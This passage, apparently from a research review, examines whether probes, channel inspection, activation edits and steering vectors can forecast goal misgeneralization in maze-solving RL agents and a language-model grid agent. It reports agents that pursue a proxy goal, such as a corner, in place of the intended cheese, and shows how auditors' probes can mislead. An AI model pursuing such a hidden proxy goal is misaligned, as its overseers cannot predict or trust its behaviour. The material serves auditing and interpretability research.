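Here each x is a distance and each b is a coefficient fitted to the runs. A penalty on the size of the coefficients pushes unhelpful ones towards zero. They fitted the model on 80% of the mazes, measured its accuracy on the other 20%, and repeated this with different random splits.

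Six of the features, used alone, did better than always predicting that the agent gets the cheese. All six measured how far the cheese was from either the decision square or the top right. The distance from the decision square to the top right did not help. The final model, which uses three distances, is 82.4% accurate and makes a little over a third fewer errors than always predicting that the agent gets the cheese.

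| Distance | Accuracy when used alone | Coefficient in the three-distance model | Accuracy of the model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from cheese to top-right square | 77.3% | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | 75.4% | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | 76.1% | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The intercept b₀ is 1.355. These numbers make sense only if the distances have been rescaled, since raw distances of ten or twenty squares would push every probability close to zero. If each distance is measured in standard deviations from its average, the model predicts a 79% chance that the mouse reaches the cheese in an average maze. Moving the cheese one standard deviation further from the corner lowers that to 49%, while increasing the number of steps to the cheese by one standard deviation lowers it only to 69%.

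The exact coefficients are hard to interpret because the distances are collinear, meaning that some of them rise and fall together. The two distances between the decision square and the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. Collinearity is usually measured by the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one feature's variation that the other features can predict. The factor is about 4.65 for these two distances, above the customary warning level of 4. In the model with all six useful features, the straight-line distances from the cheese to the top-right square and to the top-right region each have a factor of about 108, which makes the uncertainty in their coefficients roughly ten times larger than it would be if the features were unrelated.

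With that much overlap, a coefficient can change sign. The number of steps from the cheese to the top-right square has a negative coefficient when it is the only feature, but a coefficient of +1.142 in the six-feature model, which would suggest that a longer path from the corner attracts the mouse. Mini and colleagues therefore kept only the features whose signs stayed the same over 2,000 random splits of the data. The six-feature model was slightly more accurate than the reduced model, at 84.1%, but they did not trust its coefficients to show what influences the mouse.

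The paper and Peli Grietzer's post differ on some details. In the six-feature model, the coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is +0.523 in the paper and −0.523 in the post. The minus sign is probably right, since both texts list this distance among the features that kept their sign. The paper also reports that none of the three chosen features changed sign in fits on 200 random subsets of the features, but Grietzer mentions a few changes for the distance from the cheese to the corner.

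The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is more doubtful. Grietzer found that predictions in a second batch of 10,000 runs were no less accurate without this distance. The effect would be interesting if real, because discounted reward depends on the number of steps, so a policy that simply maximized reward would have no reason to respond to straight-line distance. The evidence that the number of steps matters is firmer. When the team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse became less likely to turn towards the cheese.

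Distance is also confounded with maze size. MacDiarmid, who posts as monte m, pointed out that cheese can be close to the corner in a maze of any size but far from it only in a large one. Large mazes might be harder for other reasons, and the regression doesn't include size as a feature.

Mini and colleagues tested whether the pattern was specific to one network by fitting the same three distances separately to the networks with n from 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficient for the distance from the cheese to the corner was negative in all 13 networks, ranging from −1.212 to −2.286, as was the coefficient for steps to the cheese. The coefficient for the doubtful straight-line distance was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in the n=14 network.

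The regression is consistent across networks, so a forecaster could use it to make an advance prediction by fitting it to the n=4 and n=6 agents and applying it to n=5 before running the n=5 agent. Mini and colleagues instead fitted it to each network's own runs, which is not an advance prediction. We therefore can't tell from their results how accurate such a forecast would be, but most coefficients would at least keep the same sign.

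Anyone who suspects that the mouse is drawn to the corner could make a rougher forecast without any fitting. They could rank mazes by the distance between the cheese and the corner, and predict that the mouse will neglect the cheese where that distance is greatest. The fourth commenter gave this relationship a 90% probability before seeing any results. Predictions based on the mouse's activations should at least do better than this ranking.

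It is unclear how much a forecast could improve on the regression. The policy samples its moves from the probabilities it computes, and the researchers recorded only one run per maze. If the mouse has a 60% chance of turning towards the cheese, even a perfect forecaster will be wrong in 40% of such cases, so some of the regression's errors are due to chance.

### Predicting preferences from training history

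Brown and Young take the more ambitious approach of predicting what an agent will pursue from a description of its training alone. Their agents move through 8 by 8 mazes and earn a reward for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object, and others trained on one object and then another. In some runs the maze also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. In total, they trained 298 agents.

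Training on red crosses leaves the agent's goal ambiguous, much as training with cheese in the corner does. The agent might learn to pursue red things, crosses or only red crosses. To find out, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The 24 possible objects, which include one colour and two shapes never used as training goals, form 276 pairs. Brown and Young ran each agent 100 times on every pair, for over eight million runs in all.

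The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score for each object using three quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted the favourite in about 90% of the remaining pairs that were not close to a tie. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

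Their forecasting method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network of 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers and simulates how training would change them. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one entry for each colour and shape. A red cross has a one for "red" and a one for "cross".
2. Represent the agent's preferences by a list w of ten numbers, the latent variables. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw, where S is a 10 by 10 table called the saliency matrix. It controls how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far valuing one feature spills over to others.
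3. Convert values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the probability of reaching a first is exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate training. Start all the latent variables at the same value and adjust them in 100 small steps, each of which increases J = p + τh(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the training object, h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) measures how uncertain that outcome is, and τ sets how much uncertainty remains. For a second stage of training, continue from where the first one ended.
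5. Compare the predicted choices with those of real agents, and adjust S, τ and the starting value to reduce the error. The same 57 fitted numbers serve for all agents.

Once these numbers are fixed, predicting a new agent requires only a list of its training stages. When there is no distractor, one can also see where the simulation is heading. The direction of each step is

∇J = (1 − τv) p (1 − p) Sᵀφ

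so the latent variables stop changing when the training object's value reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, which puts that value at 1.43 and the probability of reaching the object at about 81%.

Suppose an agent trains on red crosses, starting with all latent variables at zero, and then has to choose between a black cross and a red ring. The fitted saliency matrix gives values of about 0.99 for the black cross and 0.35 for the red ring, so the agent should reach the black cross first in 53% of runs, the red ring first in 28% and neither in 20% (figures are rounded). The training rewards don't favour either object, so the prediction depends entirely on how strongly other agents of this type had responded to crosses and to red.

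Brown and Young tested the method on kinds of training they had left out of the fitting. The error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly.

| Forecast | Fitted on one-stage training, tested on two-stage | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.1851 | 0.1535 |
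| The same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.2018 | 0.1577 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.2644 | 0.1900 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.3776 | 0.3656 |

The method's error is roughly half that of a forecaster who knows nothing. The first two rows differ only slightly, which suggests that most of the gain comes from knowing which objects the agent trained on, and little from knowing their order.

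Brown and Young also report that the method picks the favoured object in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs. The figure falls to 79.0% when they exclude runs in which the agent reached neither object, and this is probably the better measure of how well the method predicts preferences. Both figures are likely to be a little optimistic, because the model was fitted using behaviour from the same agents.

This comes closer to advance prediction than the maze regression, because the forecast for a new agent uses none of that agent's test runs, though it does use those of many related agents. The design also has some leakage, since Brown and Young chose the form of the model after studying how the two-stage agents behaved. For example, they included the spillover between features because they had seen it in their data.

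Nobody appears to have applied the method to the cheese and the corner. Doing so would require treating a location as a feature, like a colour or shape, and training a family of agents with different objects in different places. Even then, the method gives each object one value regardless of where it is, whereas the mouse's choice depends on how far away the cheese is. The method might therefore predict how often the mouse neglects the cheese, but not in which mazes.

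### Moving the cheese and watching

A simpler alternative to all of these forecasts is to put the cheese somewhere else and run the agent. A hundred runs would estimate the n=5 agent's success rate to within about nine percentage points, and a handful would reveal the n=1 agent's misgeneralization. This takes far less work than training related agents or interpreting channels, and it measures the behaviour directly. Inspecting the network is a waste of time for anyone who only wants to know what the mouse does. The mazes are useful for research on inspection because its predictions are easy to check against the agent's behaviour.

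Direct testing requires someone to think of moving the cheese. An evaluator who did not suspect that location mattered might vary the maze's size or wall colour and find nothing wrong. Searching for mazes with high regret relies less on the evaluator's imagination, because it doesn't require guessing the proxy goal. However, the maze generator must be able to place the cheese away from the corner, and the reward must still be correct in those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume both, and note that the reward may be wrong in unusual situations its designers did not consider.

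Testing is impossible if nobody can produce a situation that distinguishes the possible goals before the agent is in use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set this case aside as one that may need different assumptions, and point to work by Trinh and colleagues on agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations. In the mouse example, the auditor would have the weights and a supply of mazes with the cheese in the corner, but no way to make an image with the cheese anywhere else. An auditor of the n=1 agent would still have to improve on the forecast "it will go to the corner", which anyone who has read about earlier maze agents can make without examining the network.

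## Reading goal information from activations

An auditor with the weights and a supply of mazes can find out what information the network's activations contain. The usual tool is a probe, a simple model trained to predict a fact about the maze, such as the position of the cheese, from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in some form. Using this information to predict where the mouse will go is much harder.

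### Training and checking a probe

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a layer contains information about the direction of the cheese. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on many maze images and record the list of activations h at that layer. The network's own weights don't change.
2. Label each image with the true answer, taken from the game. For example, y is 1 if the path to the cheese starts upwards and 0 if it doesn't.
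3. Fit the probe. A linear probe computes P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))), where w has one weight for each activation. To predict a number, such as the column the cheese is in, the probe uses w · h + b directly.
4. Test the probe on mazes that played no part in the fitting.

When testing the probe, the auditor should hold out whole mazes rather than individual images, because two images of the same maze with the mouse one square apart are almost identical. The auditor should also disregard the probe's accuracy on the mazes used to fit it. The layer halfway through the mouse's network has 32,768 activations, and a linear probe with that many weights can usually fit any labels on a few thousand mazes.

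A probe's high accuracy on held-out data may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, fixed across sentences, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can learn this control task only by memorizing each word's label. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

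| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe has the highest accuracy, but it learns random labels almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, still recommends checking selectivity.

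A probe can also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the label. For example, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a 2023 post about the n=5 agent, reports that the maze generator always leaves squares with two even coordinates open and always makes squares with two odd coordinates walls. On any other open square, the mouse can therefore move only vertically or only horizontally, depending on which coordinate is odd. A probe that detected only the mouse's position could rule out two of the four directions there and beat random guessing without any information about the cheese.

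*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with the same problem in language models. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's reasoning will work. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. To test for this, control probes were trained on labels shuffled among states from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so they used more than position. For the mouse, the auditor could shuffle the directions among images with the mouse on the same square.

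### When the cheese and the corner share a label

None of these checks can rescue a probe for the cheese's position in the n=1 training mazes. Let c be the position of the cheese in a maze and k the position of the corner, and let ℓ be any measure of the probe's error. Since c and k are equal in every training maze,

Σ ℓ(w · h + b, c) = Σ ℓ(w · h + b, k)

for every possible choice of w and b. The best cheese probe is also the best corner probe, and both get the same score on held-out training mazes. More mazes or a more powerful probe would not change this.

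The layout of the game makes the problem worse. The mazes have odd sizes s from 3 to 25 and sit in the middle of a 25 by 25 grid. Counting from zero, the column and row of the top-right corner are both (23 + s)/2, so cheese placed there has only 12 possible positions, all on one diagonal. A probe trained to locate the cheese only has to distinguish 12 maze sizes, which it could do from the width of the border around the maze.

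Such a probe could still have high selectivity against random labels, because it does extract some information from the activations. Shuffling the cheese positions among mazes of the same size is a more revealing control. At n=1, all mazes of the same size have the cheese in the same position, so shuffling leaves the labels unchanged and selectivity is zero no matter how well the network encodes the cheese.

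If the rules allow edited images, the auditor can at least erase the cheese from some of them and train a probe to detect whether the cheese is present.

At n=5 the labels differ only slightly, since the cheese is at most four rows and four columns from the corner. If all 12 maze sizes are equally common and the cheese is equally likely to be in each column of the region, maze size alone explains about 85% of the variation in the cheese's column. A probe could therefore score well by detecting only maze size. Testing it on mazes of a single size would reveal this. If the probe still worked, that would show that the network distinguishes cheese positions within the training region.

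The network's architecture gives some reason to expect the same information outside the region. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter that responds to cheese near the corner will probably respond to cheese elsewhere, although filters can behave differently near the edges of the image. Before the results came out, one respondent to TurnTrout's questionnaire used this argument and gave a 60% chance that linear probes halfway through the network would recover the cheese's coordinates with over 70% accuracy. Another respondent gave the same outcome a 70% chance. The first had heard a little about the results, but the argument depends only on the architecture.

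### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues found channels that track the cheese's location without training a probe. They had already compared activations for the same maze with and without cheese, and built a maze editor that displayed the activations as they changed the maze. Peli Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese affected and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese left, the positive values moved left too. They checked the layer's other channels the same way and judged by eye that 11 of the 128 tracked the cheese.

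This count is somewhat rough because the team used no numerical threshold for tracking. It is also probably incomplete, since their later interventions suggested that other parts of the network respond to the cheese too. But the pattern in channel 55 is clear enough to see without a subtle statistical judgement.

An auditor who could only test the n=5 agent in training mazes could perhaps have found many of these channels too. Each channel has 16 by 16 activations for the 25 by 25 game grid, so the 5 by 5 training region covers roughly 3 by 3 activations. Even in a region this small, moving the cheese from one side to the other should visibly shift the positive values.

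An auditor who found the eleven cheese-position channels this way could be too confident that the agent follows the cheese wherever it is, because the channels look like good evidence that it pursues cheese. The n=5 agent misses the cheese often enough that an auditor who was almost certain of this forecast would score worse than one who said 50% for every maze. If the n=1 network has similar channels, the same forecast would be wrong in nearly every such maze.

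When Mini and colleagues announced their results in a post, a reader asked why they described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. The reader thought it more likely that the channel encoded a belief about where the cheese is. Another commenter replied that a motivation has to be made of simple computations like this one, and that changing where the agent locates the cheese is one way to redirect its cheese-seeking. Both descriptions fit the activations. But the distinction matters for predicting the agent's behavior, because an agent that runs past the cheese could have the same channel as one that always stops for it.

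The search was also more likely to find a cheese goal than a corner goal, because comparing images reveals only what varies between them, and the cheese is easy to vary. The later weights could encode a constant preference for going up and to the right without any channel that marks the corner. Failing to find a corner channel would therefore give an auditor little reason to rule out corner-seeking.

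### Cheese that the network registers and the mouse ignores

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a 2024 post, used probes to study this gap in the n=5 agent. It placed the mouse and the cheese in every combination of positions in a maze without walls, and left the cheese out of half of the images. Adding the cheese changed the mouse's preferred moves near the cheese but had little effect on them further away. The post predicted that probes on the later layers would have trouble detecting cheese that was too far away to affect the mouse.

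They were wrong, because the probes detected the cheese perfectly at most layers and with 90% accuracy at the policy head. When limited to the activations most correlated with the presence of cheese, a probe needed more than 100 activations for high accuracy in an early layer, but only one at the layer where Mini and colleagues found their channels. A probe with 10,000 activations from that layer also predicted the distance between mouse and cheese, with an R² of 0.98.

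The size of the cheese's effect on the activations matched the behaviour better. In the later layers, the difference between images with and without cheese was large when the mouse was next to the cheese and had mostly faded when it was about four squares away along the diagonal. A probe can stay accurate as this difference shrinks. If the cheese shifts an activation by only 0.01 and little else changes it, the probe can multiply it by a weight of 1,000 and make a confident prediction, even if the network's next layer multiplies the same activation by almost zero.

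Layers closer to the output seem a sensible place to look, because the network has presumably turned the position of the cheese into a direction by then. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of the n=5 agent. It looked for channels whose activations changed between two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. The activations of channel 121 added up to 36.7 when the path led up and 1.9 when it led right. In training mazes, a total above 30 meant that the cheese was almost certainly up.

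Channel 73 did the same for "right". The author then took 25-by-25 mazes in which the mouse was on the decision square and channel 73's activation was above 30, and recorded which path led right and which move the mouse was most likely to make.

| What lay to the right, and the mouse's likeliest move | Cheese in the training region | Cheese moved |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to the right, mouse goes right | 98% | 33% |
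| Corner to the right, mouse goes right | 0% | 65% |
| Corner to the right, mouse goes another way | 2% | 2% |

In the training region, the channel looks like a very reliable signal that the cheese is to the right. When the cheese is moved, the channel usually points to the corner, but the mouse still goes right 98% of the time. "Go right" describes the channel correctly in both cases. The auditor could not easily have learned this from training mazes, where the trained mouse nearly always goes towards the cheese, so the labels for the cheese's direction and the mouse's next move are almost identical.

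This case is more troubling than the n=1 confusion. At a decision square, the cheese and the corner are in different directions by definition, so an auditor who checked these squares in training mazes would have separated the two goals properly. Channel 121 pointed to the cheese in 98% of cases, and the auditor's forecast would still have been wrong. The author warns that the contrast is somewhat exaggerated, since decision squares in training mazes tend to be closer to the cheese and the corner. The chance that the channel pointed to the cheese also fell as the cheese got further from the corner.

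Some networks encode plans that extend beyond the next move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In some of its channels, a high activation at a location means that the network will push a box there in a particular direction. Reading these channels reveals a planned route, which is closer to a forecast of behaviour than an object's position is. For the n=1 mouse, though, a planned route in a training maze would end at both the cheese and the corner, so it wouldn't show which one the mouse was pursuing.

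### An agent with several targets

The mouse has only one object to pursue. In 2026, researchers extended the work to Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opens the matching locks and then takes a gem. They trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, and used linear probes to predict the agent's current target and the direction it was moving.

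| Layer | Current target | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Convolutional 2 | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolutional 3 (conv3a) | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolutional 4 (conv4a) | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

The researchers concluded that the network identifies its target before working out how to reach it. This is plausible, but the 99.3% result has the same weakness as a cheese probe. In ordinary levels the order is fixed, so the keys still on the screen determine the current target. A probe that detected only whether the blue key was present could identify when the blue key was the target. Reading the agent's choice would require levels where the visible objects don't determine it. When the researchers removed the locks and put each object in a different arm of a cross-shaped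 maze, the agent still went for the blue key first 93% of the time, although it could have gone straight to the gem.

The 20% in the first row is also misleading. Some individual channels in that layer detected a particular key or the gem with over 90% accuracy. A linear probe on the whole layer could in principle use only those channels, so its low score is probably due to a fitting problem. An auditor shouldn't conclude from one failed probe that the information is missing.

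The Heist network did not appear to have separate channels for separate targets. When the researchers ran the agent along the same path in a T-shaped maze and swapped the object at the end, the same channels responded each time, but at different average levels. As the agent moved, the averages for different objects rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth. Someone who had read about channel 55 might search for a single "blue key channel" and miss this pattern.

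They suspected that several distinct features might be mixed together in each channel, and tried to separate them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations h as a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs the original from it:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The simplest form of training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|. The first term penalizes bad reconstructions, and the second penalizes using many entries of z at once. Ideally, each entry of z stands for one recognizable feature, such as "the green key is the target".

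The researchers trained five autoencoders for each of two layers, with four times as many entries as the layer had channels. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the agent performed about as well as before (99.6% and 102% of its original performance). The new entries, however, behaved like the old channels, responding to several targets at different strengths. The researchers took this to confirm that the network encodes targets by magnitude. But a light sparsity penalty could also leave the original mixture mostly intact, so the result is stronger evidence that shared features exist than that separate ones don't.

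The researchers found a better clue by tracking activations through whole episodes. Strongly negative values marked the parts of the maze the agent had yet to visit, and these values rose towards zero as it collected each object. One channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. This suggested raising the activations might make the agent behave as if it were later in the game. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer made it go to the green key first in 94% of runs. Subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key in 52%, which the researchers could not fully explain.

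### A language model on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried similar probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that reasons in text before it acts. The model received a text version of a grid, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and had to move to a goal cell identified in the prompt.

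Each probe took the model's activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding. Repeating this for every cell gave a map of the grid. On 11 by 11 grids, a small neural probe labelled 75.7% of cells correctly, while a linear probe labelled only 39.1% correctly. The neural probe found the goal cell 83–99% of the time, depending on the size of the grid, but often labelled neighbouring cells as the goal too.

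The gap between the two probes doesn't really show that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, though Arghal and colleagues take it as a sign of this. A linear probe gives each cell type a score of the form a · h + bx + cy + d, so along any row of the grid, the difference between the "goal" and "open" scores changes by the same amount from one cell to the next. The probe therefore can't score "goal" above "open" in one cell and below it in the cells on both sides. It would have failed even if the model had stored the goal's coordinates in the simplest possible way.

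The decoded maps partly matched the model's behaviour. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal for the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Some of these mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map. However, the 57.9% figure needs a control, because moving the goal at random to a nearby cell would also make some wrong moves look right. After the model had reasoned, the map probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe became better at predicting the next move (up from 41.5% to 66.5%). An auditor might therefore get a different impression of the model's goal depending on when the probe reads the activations.

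In another experiment, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. When two equally short paths led to the goal, the model took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. A probe with the five labels above could locate the goal perfectly but would not detect this tendency to go for the key, because "key" isn't one of its labels. The mouse's auditor would have the same problem if the list of things to look for left out the corner, or some more unusual proxy goal.

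### Reading the value head

The value head looks like a shortcut, because an auditor could look for the positions it rates highest and take those as the agent's goal. But the policy does not use this estimate when it acts. Both heads compute weighted sums of the same activations h:

V = v · h + c for the value, and z = Wh + b for the action scores

During training, PPO uses V to estimate whether an action turned out better than expected, and adjusts W accordingly. After training, V has no effect on the agent's moves. The weights in v and W are separate, so even if the heads agree in every training maze, they may still disagree in a new one.

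Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent whose value head suggested a different goal from the one its behavior showed. They collected its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The estimates were also at least as sensitive to the pixels of the end wall as to those of the coin. Judging by the value head alone, one would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, but the agent ran straight through the wall once it was permeable.

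The value head would still have been of some use. An auditor could have erased the coin from training levels, seen that the value estimate hardly changed, and correctly suspected that the agent would ignore a coin placed elsewhere. The value head was wrong only about the agent's actual goal, which was to move right.

In a questionnaire, TurnTrout asked how often the n=5 mouse's most probable move would also lead to the highest value. Separate questions covered the training region and decision squares in moved-cheese mazes, where the answer could be quite different. In the n=1 training mazes, a value head that rates the corner highly and a policy that follows the cheese would agree at every square.

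## Testing which internal signals drive the agent's choices

Elazar and colleagues point out in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) that a successful probe is not evidence for or against a model using the information the probe extracts. With an intervention, a researcher can test for a causal effect by changing some activations while the network runs, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the agent's moves change. If they do, those activations affect the agent's choice, at least in that maze.

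A careful removal test has several parts. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) gives four, which for the mouse would be:

1. Do the activations contain the position of the cheese?
2. Does the mouse reach the cheese less often when the researcher removes that information?
3. Is the drop larger than after removing the same amount of random information?
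4. Does the mouse recover when the researcher puts the information back?

The third question matters because almost any large disturbance makes a network perform worse.

At n=1, a test could pass on all four counts and still mislead. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that if removing either of two properties has the same effect on behaviour, nobody can tell which one the model was using. In the n=1 training mazes, the cheese is always in the corner, so a procedure that removes whatever predicts the cheese's position would make exactly the same change as one aimed at the corner.

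Most published interventions were made on the n=5 agent by researchers who already knew how it misbehaved. It is unclear how much an auditor with only training mazes could have learned from the same experiments.

### Swapping the cheese channels between mazes

Mini and colleagues had identified 11 channels, about halfway through the n=5 network, that seemed to track the cheese. They used resampling to test whether the mouse's moves depend on these channels. They ran the network on one maze and stored the channels' activations. Then they ran it on another maze, replaced the same channels' activations with the stored values, and let the remaining layers compute a move as usual.

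If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, swapping in values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if the walls are different. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were there. Mini and colleagues tested this across 200 mazes. The swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed, and in 11% when they matched. The channels clearly affect the choice, mostly through the position of the cheese. They may also carry other information about the maze, which would explain the 11%, but a small disturbance could also change the choice when two actions were almost equally likely.

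A second measurement gave a weaker result. The researchers calculated how much a swap changed the probabilities of the five actions at every open square in 30 mazes, then averaged over the squares. As a control, they did the same with 11 other randomly chosen channels.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
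| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese makes a difference for the cheese channels and not for the others, as expected. But if the cheese channels carried only the position of the cheese, the 0.88% figure should be close to zero, and it is higher than the figure for the random channels. Mini and colleagues think they may have picked channels that have a large effect on the moves in general. A comparison in their announcement post fits this explanation. Swapping channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18% when the cheese position matched and 0.31% when it was random, while swapping channel 52, which they did not think tracked the cheese, changed them by 0.06% in both cases.

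The average also obscures the effect at the squares that matter most. A 25 by 25 maze has 337 open squares, and on most of them the cheese doesn't affect the best move. If a swap reversed the mouse's choice at the decision square and did nothing elsewhere, the average would change by only 0.3%. One reader of the post suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse visits it. The 40% figure at decision squares is more useful for predicting where the mouse will go.

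In the remaining 60% of decision squares, the most likely action stayed the same. In some of these, the new cheese position probably called for the same move. In others, the mouse seems to have ignored the new position, just as it ignores real cheese. When the researchers swapped in channels from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually still headed for the top right. This suggests that the misbehaviour comes at least partly from how the rest of the network uses these channels, and not from a failure to locate the cheese.

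An auditor of the n=5 agent could have swapped the channels' values between training mazes with the cheese in different squares of the 5 by 5 region. This would probably have shown that the channels guide the mouse's last few steps. It would not have shown what happens when the channels have the values for cheese on the far side of the maze, because no training maze of the same size produces those values.

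### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

The auditor can get around this by setting activations by hand. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at a position of their choice, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. That is far above the channel's normal value of about 0.6 where the cheese is. The mouse often went to the chosen position and ignored the real cheese. Turner had guessed this would happen but, by the team's account, ran the experiment before writing down a prediction.

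To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from 100 mazes, targeted each open square in turn, and calculated a normalized path probability. For a target t steps from the start, this is

P = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

where each a is the action that leads along the shortest path from square s. Taking the t-th root makes short and long paths comparable. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they made a weaker edit (+1.0) to all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

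These numbers are less impressive than they look. Suppose the target is 20 steps away. The mouse takes the right action with probability 0.99 on 19 of those steps, but with probability 0.01 at the one fork that matters. P is then 0.79, even though the mouse will almost never go straight to the target. An auditor who wants to predict the mouse's choice should look at the fork.

The edit worked less well the farther the target was from the path between the start and the top-right corner. It still raised the probability of reaching squares at every distance, but the more distant squares started with a lower probability. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, Turner estimated offhand that such edits would bring the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. Similarly, the mouse is more likely to ignore real cheese when the cheese is far from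 the corner.

This makes the channel 55 edit the most promising of these experiments for an advance prediction. An auditor who had found the channel in training mazes could erase the cheese, write a signal into the channel at various places outside the training region, and record where the mouse ignored it. The auditor would then predict that the mouse ignores real cheese in the same places. No image in this procedure has cheese outside the training region. A blind test would need a rule on whether auditors may write activations as well as read them, since this procedure comes close to running the forbidden test. But that similarity would make the method useful in a real audit where nobody can produce the new situation.

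The forecast might be inaccurate. The researchers chose the value of 5.5 because it worked, and an auditor who used 0.6 might see no effect and wrongly conclude that the mouse ignores all cheese. An auditor who used 5.5 might see the mouse follow a signal much stronger than any real cheese produces. A single channel is also only part of the information that the later layers receive. When Peli Grietzer set all of channel 55 to zero, the mouse's attraction to cheese weakened only slightly, presumably because other channels carry the same information. Copying the pattern of all 11 channels from a training maze and shifting it across the grid would be more realistic, but nobody appears to have made a forecast this way.

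### Adding and subtracting steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed pattern that a researcher adds to a layer's activations to change what the network does. Mini and colleagues built one for the cheese. Let A(m, c, s) be the activations of the layer with the 11 channels, for maze m, cheese at c and the mouse at s. With s₀ as the starting square and ∅ for no cheese, the cheese vector is

v_cheese = A(m, c, s₀) − A(m, ∅, s₀)

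and the edited activations, at every step of the run, are

A′ = A(m, c, s) + α v_cheese

With α = −1 and the mouse still on its starting square, the terms cancel and leave A(m, ∅, s₀), so subtracting the vector has exactly the same effect as erasing the cheese from the image. Once the mouse has moved, the two interventions are no longer identical, and only experiments can show whether the subtraction still works.

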